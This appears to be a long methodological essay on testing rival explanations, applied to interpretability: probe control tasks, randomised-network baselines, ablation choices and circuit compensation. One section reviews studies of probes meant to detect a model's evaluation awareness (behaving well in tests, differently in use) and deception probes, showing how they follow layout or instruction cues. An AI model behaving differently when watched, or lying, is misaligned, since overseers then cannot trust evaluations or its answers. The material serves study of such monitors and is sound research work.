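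A second success on a new prediction can count against the hypothesis if the likelihood ratio favours a rival. Here, the second consequence usually fails to hold even if the hypothesis is true, whereas a source biased towards positive reports will confirm it every time. Given the first report, a second positive report has a probability of about 0.50 if the hypothesis is true and 0.92 if it is false. The new test therefore did discriminate between the hypothesis and the rival explanation that the source always gives positive reports, and the result favoured the rival.

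More variety still helped in most of the combinations of probabilities that Claveau and Grenier examined. Testing the same consequence twice did better in 28 per cent of them when both reports came from one source, and in 18 per cent when the sources were independent. These percentages are shares of the combinations examined and don't measure how often scientists meet such cases. The models also treat an unreliable source as completely uninformative, whereas *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) models instruments with chance errors or partial bias. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb, which a researcher who can estimate the likelihood ratio does not need.

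### Listing rivals or measuring widely

To estimate a likelihood ratio, a researcher needs a rival to compare the claim with. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, the geologist T. C. Chamberlin recommended starting with several. He warned that scientists develop a parental affection for a favourite theory and then press the facts to fit it. Scientists who work with several hypotheses are less attached to any one of them and more likely to notice what each fails to explain.

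In *Strong Inference*, Platt (1964) combined this advice with Francis Bacon's older idea that scientists should proceed by exclusion. The researcher lists alternative hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, carries it out cleanly, then divides whatever remains into narrower hypotheses and starts again. Platt thought this explained why molecular biology was advancing so fast. For example, after Watson and Crick proposed that DNA has two strands, biologists asked whether the strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl labelled DNA with isotopes of different density and showed that the strands separate.

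The physicist Leo Szilard argued for this method at a conference in 1958. He said that cells could make proteins in only about five ways, and that a few experiments would distinguish them. A cell biologist objected that no two cells are alike. *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, a later assessment of Platt's article, reports that critics have since accused him of idealising his favourite fields and getting some of their history wrong.

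Ruling out rivals also works badly when several causes act together. A summary of Chamberlin's paper by SERC, a science-education centre at Carleton College, gives the example of the Great Lakes, which probably owe their shape to rivers, glaciers and movements of the Earth's crust. A geologist who kept only one of these explanations would have been wrong. Chamberlin was willing to keep more than one hypothesis at the end.

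John Wentworth's *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, the post about the sign-up pages, objects to an earlier step in the method, listing the rival explanations. Wentworth argues that researchers don't know which confounds matter, and if so, the true explanation will probably not be on their list. He adds that if they do understand an experiment well enough to know exactly what it measures, they can usually predict the result and will learn nothing from it. He prefers instruments that record a lot at once. He points out that Edward Jenner's trial of the first vaccine led only to that vaccine, whereas Louis Pasteur's work with a microscope led to several in quick succession. He also cites modern work on causation, which shows that correlations among three or more variables can sometimes reveal what causes what, even though a correlation between two cannot.

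The painted maze shows that the result of a well-understood experiment can be hard to predict. The researcher knows exactly which explanations test B separates, but before running it would put the chance of success at 44 per cent. Yes-or-no tests also differ greatly in how much they reveal. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a question whose two answers are equally likely. After one success in test A, repeating test A would yield about 0.1 bits of information about which explanation is true, while running test B would yield about 0.37.

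Wentworth criticises a study of 17 young poison frogs that found similar levels of activity within families and suggested genes as part of the reason. From the abstract alone, he guessed a plausible rival explanation, that siblings were alike because they grew up in the same surroundings. The paper's description of how the frogs live supported his guess, since fathers carry their tadpoles to pools of water in plants. The researchers could test this explanation with a yes-or-no experiment, moving half of each brood to another family's pool and checking whether the separated siblings still resemble each other.

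Measuring many things also produces chance correlations, as the commenter on the post objected. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests on unrelated variables, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent. The usual remedy is to treat the correlation as a new hypothesis and test it on fresh data, which again requires a narrow experiment.

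Wide measurement is most useful when a result is surprising, when every listed explanation predicts it badly, or when nobody knows the system well enough to list explanations. Exclusion is better once there are a few plausible rivals that predict different results. Brown needed both methods to study the motion of pollen grains. He was examining their shape, and could discover the motion only because his microscope showed more than he was looking for. He then compared pollen with powdered rock to rule out life as the cause.

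### When the test itself may be at fault

Excluding a hypothesis is harder than Platt's scheme suggests. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the apparatus and the conditions. If the prediction fails, one of these assumptions may be wrong instead of the hypothesis.

In test B, the researcher assumes that the chemical that masks the smell of the paint does not upset the rats. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that this is true. Rats that see the colours succeed with a probability of 0.95 if the chemical leaves them undisturbed and 0.2 if it upsets them. Together these give the figure of 0.8 used earlier:

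0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8

If the test fails even though the rats see the colours, the probability that the chemical upset them rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A researcher already convinced that the rats see colour can therefore reasonably blame the chemical.

The researcher can test this excuse with a matched control, using the same chemical in an unpainted maze the rats already know. If they run as well as usual, the chemical has not upset them. The failure of test B then lowers the probability of colour vision to 0.05 instead of 0.16, provided the other two explanations predict the same results as before. Bovens and Hartmann give a similar example from archaeology, where researchers can check a dating technique on objects with a reliable date chiselled into them.

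Some assumptions are harder to separate from the hypothesis, because both belong to the same theory. Bovens and Hartmann point out that Bayesian treatments of Duhem's problem usually assume that the two are independent. In their model, a link between them makes a successful test less convincing if the hypothesis was probable to begin with, since the hypothesis and the assumption could be wrong together. If the hypothesis was improbable, the link makes a success more convincing, because each makes the other more credible.

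Successful tests also depend on assumptions. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, observes that a person's weight does not by itself explain the reading on a scale, because the scale also has to be working. She accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but doubts that it extends to most comparisons of computer models. Suppose that several models of an epidemic all predict that an intervention will eradicate the disease. Even if it really would, that can't explain why the models agree unless they are also good enough to detect it.

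### When the tests disagree

Another objection to relying on several methods, raised by the philosopher Jacob Stegenga, is that they often give conflicting results. Agreement may be impressive, but when one experiment succeeds and another fails, a researcher needs to know how to weigh them.

If the researcher trusts the probabilities, Bayes's rule can combine conflicting results. Suppose that two laboratories run test B and only one of them succeeds. The success multiplies the odds of colour against smell by 8, and the failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Together they multiply the odds by about 1.8, so the two results almost cancel out. But the disagreement is also a reason to doubt the probabilities. One laboratory may have masked the smell badly or upset its rats, and a problem like these would make the conflicting results much less surprising.

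Counting the tests that succeeded and failed is therefore usually less useful than finding how they differ. Schupbach mentions the bacterial mesosome, a bag-shaped membrane that biologists saw in early electron micrographs. Whether it appeared depended on how they had prepared the sample. If mesosomes were a normal part of the cell, the method of preparation should have made little difference. If the preparation created them, some methods should have produced them and others not. The disagreement between methods favoured the second explanation, and biologists concluded that mesosomes were artefacts.

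A result that varies can support a claim in the same way. Brownian motion persisted across different particles and liquids, but it varied with the temperature of the liquid and the size of the particles. Molecular collisions would explain this, because molecules move faster in a warmer liquid and push small particles more easily than large ones.

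## What else could a probe's accuracy reflect?

A probe that distinguishes nouns from verbs may have memorised individual words, or it may be detecting something else that varies with part of speech, such as a trace of the previous word. Its accuracy also may not show that the model has learned to represent parts of speech, because the information may be available in any network that processes the same sentences, even one with random weights. Even if the model has learned to represent parts of speech, it may never use them.

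All four explanations predict a high score, so each needs a test of its own.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get by memorising words. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with a standard set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For every word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, and then gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Table" might be an adverb in every sentence, for example. They trained a probe on the same activations as before to predict these random tags, and tested it on new sentences. ELMo cannot have learned tags that the researchers made up, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and recalling its tag. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and they defined a probe's selectivity as the difference between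 its two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags, so its selectivity was 26.0. A larger probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was 4.5. The larger probe was hardly any better at the real task but much better at learning random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

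Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular way of restraining probes by switching off random units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity. The problem was worse when the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. Here the probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on the control task (93.0 per cent) than on the real one (92.3).

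Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. Linear probes tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but they were also about six points better at learning random tags from the first layer. The first layer's small advantage on the real task may only mean that each word's identity is easier to read there, rather than that the layer represents parts of speech better.

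Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, replied that restricting a probe's size is a mistake. They treat probing as a way to estimate how much information the activations *R* carry about a property *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A poor probe leaves more uncertainty than *H*(*T* | *R*), so it underestimates how much information the activations carry about the property. The most accurate probe gives the closest estimate, even if that probe is large. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the property or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can learn to predict the property only from information in the activations.

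They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people who know a language have memorised many words. They point out that the best solution to the control task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new.

The argument is sound if the claim is only that the information is present, but Pimentel and colleagues show that this claim is nearly trivial. As long as a network produces different activations for different sentences, its activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. A researcher would therefore learn about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. A more interesting claim is that the network has put the information into a form that its later layers can easily use, and limiting the probe is relevant to that claim. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and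 recommend that researchers properly define "ease of extraction".

Two other papers from 2020 tried to account for how much data or complexity a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This number goes up if the probe needs many examples or parameters. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing accuracy against complexity, because a researcher can game either one alone.

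Low selectivity does not always mean that the probe itself learned the task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels.

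The random labels also have to be chosen to test for the shortcut the researcher suspects. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), networks had to track properties of a sequence, such as whether a count was odd or even. The control probes were trained on labels shuffled between whole sequences. On the odd-or-even task, they scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real probes scored at least 99.97 per cent. This is good evidence that the real probes did not rely on position in the sequence, but it is not evidence against memorising tokens, because the shuffling left tokens without consistent labels for the control probes to memorise.

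### Was the information already in the input?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. The scan divided the brain into a very large number of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

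*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. The researchers gave BERT random weights instead of trained ones and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence, found the main directions of variation at each layer, and tested whether each direction correlated with the review being positive or negative. Without a correction for the number of tests, some of the correlations were statistically significant. A simple probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment with some success.

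A correction for multiple tests would remove the chance correlations. But a probe could still succeed on a randomised network, because random weights transform the input in a consistent way. A sentence containing "dreadful" produces different activations from one containing "delightful", and a probe can learn the difference even if the network has learned nothing.

A randomised network is therefore a useful matched control, because it keeps the architecture, the input and the probe but removes the training. The researcher first trains a probe on the real network and records its score, then repeats this on *B* copies with fresh random weights. The proportion of copies that do at least as well gives a *p*-value:

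*p* = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 100 randomised networks does as well as the trained one, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applied this test to three probing tasks, using 100 randomised networks for each. On sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on randomised networks, and the effects were much smaller than when the same scores were compared with a simple baseline.

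The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160m. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model first assigns to the tokens, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer, and the trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the randomised networks. This is very strong evidence that the trained layers contribute something, but not necessarily a lot, because randomised networks differ so little from one another that even a small improvement is many standard deviations.

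A trained network that fails this test may still contain the property. Much of the information about parts of speech in the embeddings survives the randomised layers, so the trained layers may contain it as well. Failure means only that the probe's accuracy is no evidence that training put the property there. Randomising everything shows what training as a whole has added, whereas keeping the embeddings and randomising the rest shows what the later layers have added. Researchers have found similar results with other tools, including sparse autoencoders, which can produce plausible features from randomised networks.

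Pimentel and colleagues used a different control to measure what context adds. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, a method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Knowing fastText's numbers reduced it to 0.39 bits, and BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23. BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the original uncertainty, and it had any advantage in only five of the eleven languages they studied. Even for grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, the largest advantage was 12 per cent. The comparison shows that a probe can predict parts of speech very well from a network that makes little use of context. It does not show how much BERT's training contributed, because fastText is also trained on text.

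Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that controls on the labels, like Hewitt and Liang's, are equivalent to controls on the activations, like the fastText comparison, if both are randomised. But fastText vectors are not random. In practice, the comparison with random tags measures how well a probe can memorise, while the comparison with fastText measures how much of the real task a probe can do without context.

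### Is the probe following something else?

Safety researchers want to know whether models can tell when someone is testing them, an ability they call evaluation awareness. A model with this ability might behave well in tests and differently in ordinary use. Several studies have trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary requests, and treated high accuracy as evidence of evaluation awareness. But benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, and ordinary requests rarely do, so layout is a confound.

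Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by varying them independently. The study used benchmark questions, the opening messages of real chats, chat messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and the opening turns of dialogues from a conversational benchmark. Devbunova also matched the benchmark questions and chat messages for length. She trained one probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, as in earlier studies, and another on all four kinds of prompt, so that layout no longer indicated whether a prompt was an evaluation. The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that the probes classified as evaluation, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

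| Prompts | Standard probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Chat messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Dialogues from a benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The standard probe evidently followed the layout. Rewriting the chat messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was not reacting to formal language. The confound looked weaker at first than it was because some of the rewritten messages accidentally included answers. Until Devbunova removed them, the probe classified only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation.

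The balanced probe did much better, but it may have learned to recognise the four collections that supplied both its training and test prompts. It also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, although researchers wrote those prompts to test models. This counts against the claim that the probe detects evaluation in general, but it is not decisive, since a harmful request from a benchmark may look just like one from a real user, and the model may not recognise it as a test.

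To avoid the confound, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and match in style, length and topic. Only one prompt in each pair refers to a benchmark or test. This makes layout an unlikely explanation, but the probe might still be detecting words like "benchmark". Ruling that out would require evaluations that don't mention being evaluations.

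Probes for lying have a similar problem. Their training data often contrast a model told to be honest with one told to deceive, so a probe can learn to detect the instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three models. The models answered each factual question once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant. Many of the probes failed when both answers followed the same role instructions, so that a probe could not use the instructions to tell which was true.

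To find out what the probes were detecting, they built three datasets that set truth against a suspected confound. In one, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores the answers "(13)" and "[11]". The probe should score "(13)" higher if it detects truth and "[11]" higher if it detects obedience. Another dataset gives the model examples in which false answers earn a reward, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one. In the last, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but the model isn't instructed to say so.

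Data in which truth and the confound conflict provide a more discriminating test than data in which they are unrelated. If they are unrelated, a probe that follows the confound would score about 50 per cent, but so would a probe that has learned nothing. If they conflict, a probe that follows the confound is consistently wrong.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, which the researchers trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. Its success on the bracket test is weaker evidence that it generalises than its success on the other two, because its training data had already separated truth from obedience.

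More varied training data can also help. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. On Google's Gemma 3 models, deception probes scored above 0.96 on clean data but became unreliable when the data changed. Probes trained on a mixture of styles averaged between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from their training data. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the failures. The result rules out a dependence on the training styles, but the probes could still rely on some other cue that the old and new styles share.

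A probe's performance can depend mostly on the instructions used to produce its training examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in how well deception probes performed. They infer that the instructions capture an intent to deceive, and that different kinds of deception need different probes. But performance would also depend heavily on the instructions if each probe had learned something peculiar to its own set. One way to test whether probes detect intent is to check whether they flag honest text that resembles deception. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, runs this test on texts that include harmless sarcasm and recitation, and reports that existing deception probes often flag them.

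*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes classifiers that use only the wording of a statement, without the model's activations. On most datasets of true and false statements, they do little better than guessing, so wording alone cannot explain an accurate truth probe on those datasets. When such a classifier is trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller, it gets every answer wrong, because the cues it learned now indicate the opposite answer. On the same test, published truth probes scored 7 per cent with Llama-2-13B and 55 per cent with the larger Llama-2-70B. The paper notes that both did better than wording alone, but 7 per cent suggests that the probe on the smaller model relied on much the same cues.

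A probe's accuracy can also reflect different things at different layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares a direction that separates true from false statements in general with one that separates affirmative statements correctly but is reversed on negated ones. At layer 7, the second direction accounts for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general one for about 10 per cent. By the middle layers, the general direction is stronger. A probe on an early layer may therefore be detecting a mixture of truth and negation, even if the model represents truth in later layers.

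Researchers can test for this by training a probe on affirmative statements and testing it on negated ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) does this on six topics and counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation. This is a lenient standard. A probe that scores 0.55 does better than one that reverses its answers, but that score is weak evidence that the probe detects truth.

It makes sense to look for cues like these before training a probe. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) cites an audit of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly. A classifier given only an answer's length, negations and hedging separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.715. Removing the worst pairs of answers lowered the AUROC to 0.528.

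When researchers can't remove a cue, they can build it into the control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The control probes are trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which keeps the link with position but breaks any other. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another, so they must have been detecting something besides position.

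### Does the network use the property?

A network may encode a property that does not affect its behaviour. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They selected about 70,000 training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help a network trained only on them to do the task. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for tense.

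The probes did about equally well whether or not the property they detected had been useful in training. With one type of network, they identified tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy when it had been useless and 82.9 per cent when it had been useful, where guessing would give 50 per cent. For whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, the figures were 78.8 and 79.5 per cent.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which other researchers had already trained on a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the scores for tense fell to about 63 and 64 per cent, but the probes still did about as well on networks that had no use for tense as on the others. In another experiment, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random later in some of the strings.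 Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was noise. Networks with fewer units encoded less of it.

These networks were much smaller than modern language models, so the effect may differ in size in those models. The logical point still applies, because it requires only one clear case in which a probe succeeds on a property the network cannot be using for its task.

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to intervene. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. For each property, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did almost no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions,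 because any large deletion is likely to make BERT's predictions somewhat worse.

The table shows results for BERT's final activations when the word it had to predict was visible in the input. All figures are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
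| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Removing parts of speech damaged BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses them, or something closely tied to them, to predict words. Probes could also find the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, but removing this information did no harm. This case is enough to show that a probe can accurately detect a property that BERT's predictions don't depend on. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much BERT's predictions depended on the property, though they studied only six properties.

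BERT may still use phrase boundaries elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may use this information before it reaches the final activations. When the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, as in most of its training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than random deletions did. Their method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and a network might be able to use a property in some other form.

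The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. To remove them, the researchers deleted 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, but deleting 738 random directions reduced accuracy almost as much. When they hid the word, accuracy was 4.7 per cent after either deletion, so the test could not show whether BERT used grammatical relations.

Elazar and colleagues also tested whether they had removed anything besides the property. They gave BERT the correct labels separately and retrained its final step. Word prediction recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information.

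*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) confirms that the original method can be too crude. In two of the three cases it examines, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. This did not happen with two newer methods that remove information more precisely.

A probe that passes one of these tests can fail another. For example, a linear probe may be bad at learning random tags but still follow the layout of a prompt. A trained network may also encode a property much better than a randomised one without using that property.

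| Rival explanation | Test | Result that counts against the rival | Result that leaves it standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe learned the task itself | Train the same probe on random labels, fixed for each word | It does much worse on the random labels | It does almost as well on the random labels |
| The information was already in the input | Train the same probe on randomised networks | The trained network does clearly better, and the difference is what training added | The randomised networks do about as well |
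| The probe follows a surface cue | Test it where the cue and the property conflict | Its answers follow the property | Its answers follow the cue |
| The network encodes the property but does not use it | Remove the property, and separately remove as many random directions | Removing the property does much more damage | Removing the property does no damage, or no more than removing random directions |

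## What else could the effect of an ablation or a patch reflect?

When a model fails a task after a researcher removes one of its components, the component may have been doing that task, or removing it may have pushed later activations outside their normal range and damaged the model in general. When the model does not fail, other components may have compensated. When a patch changes the answer as expected, it may have worked through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

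### Zero, mean and resample ablation

A researcher who removes an activation has to replace it with something, because the later layers still require an input. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation, which is the same operation as activation patching, replaces it with the activation from another input, usually one with the same structure but a different correct answer.

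Suppose a unit always takes values between 9 and 11, and the later layers have adapted to this. Setting it to 10, its mean, removes whatever information about the input the variation between 9 and 11 carried. Setting it to 0 also removes the constant 10, which the later layers may need for every task. Resampling replaces the unit's value with its value on another input, which might be 9.3. The model does produce that value, but it brings in information about the other input.

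Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that the choice of ablation can determine which connections belong to a circuit. They studied a tiny model that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so its workings were known exactly. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries the position of each token, and positions are the same in every input. Resample ablation puts the same positions back and changes nothing, so the connection would be left out of the circuit. It would be included under zero ablation, which deletes the position information the model needs.

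An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when evaluating three automatic circuit-finding methods, all based on resample ablation. None fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues evaluated the methods against the resample-ablation circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly. Neither circuit is wrong, because a connection is necessary only for a particular task, and the choice of ablation helps define whether that task includes keeping track of positions.

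### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

A researcher can start from an input the model handles correctly and try to break the behaviour, or start from a corrupted input and try to restore it. Either way, the researcher can change the activations of the proposed circuit or of everything else. The table shows what should happen in each of the four combinations if the circuit does the task.

| Starting input | Activations replaced | Expected result | What it supports |
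|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The circuit's, with corrupted ones | The model fails | The circuit is necessary |
| Original | Everything else's, with corrupted ones | The model still succeeds | The circuit is sufficient |
| Corrupted | The circuit's, with original ones | The original answer returns | The circuit is sufficient to change the answer |
| Corrupted | Everything else's, with original ones | The original answer does not return | The rest is not sufficient without the circuit |

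Miller and colleagues point out that restoring a circuit's activations is a less strict test of sufficiency than ablating everything else. The restored activations can pass information through connections outside the circuit, so those connections may contribute to the result.

Removing a component and restoring it can also give opposite results. If two heads both supply a name and the model needs only one of them, removing either head leaves the answer intact, but restoring either one brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, removing either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Doing both experiments can therefore distinguish components that duplicate each other from components that work only together.

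### Did the edit cause general damage?

If an ablation pushes a model's activations far outside their normal range, the model may fail at almost anything. The simplest matched control is to ablate the same number of random components, much as amnesic probing compares removing a property's directions with removing random ones.

*Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) applies this control to circuits of 250 connections that a model appears to use when it scores data samples for usefulness. Zero-ablating a circuit left the correlation between the scores before and after ablation below 0.1, while ablating random connections left it above 0.89. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit did better than all 100 of its random sets.

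These results count against the idea that any edit of that size would have the same effect. But many connections probably contribute very little to a given task, so removing a random set may change the activations much less than removing the circuit does. A stricter control would also match the random components to the circuit's by layer and by how much removing them changes the activations.

General damage is a less likely explanation when a circuit still works after the researcher ablates everything else. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help it, so they are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. The paper also checks that ablating the parts it considers relevant destroys performance. It uses mean ablation throughout, but reports that its circuits did much worse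 under causal scrubbing, a stricter method that swaps an activation only with ones the hypothesis treats as equivalent.

The way a model fails can also rule out general damage. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a task in which every sum in the examples is one too high, such as "1 + 1 = 3", and the model has to continue the pattern. When the researchers ablated the attention heads they thought were adding the one, the model stopped giving off-by-one answers and got every ordinary sum right. A badly damaged model should have been worse at ordinary addition too. The result was the same with zero ablation, mean ablation and a third method tailored to each prompt, so it did not depend on the replacement value.

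One rival explanation is that off-by-one addition is harder than ordinary addition, and mild damage affects harder tasks first. Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain damage on the mind, have the same problem when a patient loses one ability and keeps another. They usually look for a double dissociation, meaning a second patient with the opposite pattern. For example, some patients can repeat a short list of numbers but cannot form lasting memories, while others form lasting memories but can repeat only one or two numbers. Difficulty alone can't explain both patterns, because each group fails at the task the other can do.

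In a language model, the equivalent is to find one set of components whose removal impairs task X much more than task Y, and another whose removal impairs Y much more than X. Finding both may be impossible if one task is part of the other. A model that could no longer add would also fail at off-by-one addition, even if separate heads add the one.

A double dissociation does not prove that the two tasks have separate mechanisms. Suppose two heads contribute to both tasks, and the first supplies 70 per cent of what the model needs for X and 30 per cent of what it needs for Y, while the second supplies the rest. Removing the first head impairs X more, and removing the second impairs Y more, although the tasks share all their components. A researcher who searches all 10,296 pairs of heads in a 144-head model will also find some double dissociations by chance, and should retest any that turn up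 on fresh inputs.

### Did other components compensate?

Suppose a model's score for the correct answer is 4.0, of which head A contributes 3.0, head B 0.2 and everything else 0.8. When a researcher removes A, B's contribution rises to 2.2.

| Heads removed | A | B | Everything else | Score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 | – |
| A | 0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
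| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Removing A alone lowers performance by only 1.0, so a researcher who did nothing else would greatly underestimate its contribution. If the two heads worked independently, removing both should lower performance by 1.2, but it lowers it by 3.2. The extra 2.0 could be the amount that B took over from A, or both heads could always have supplied the answer, with the model needing only one of them. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher can check whether B's output changes when A is removed.

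The best-known case is in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John sat down, John passed the salt to", where the correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

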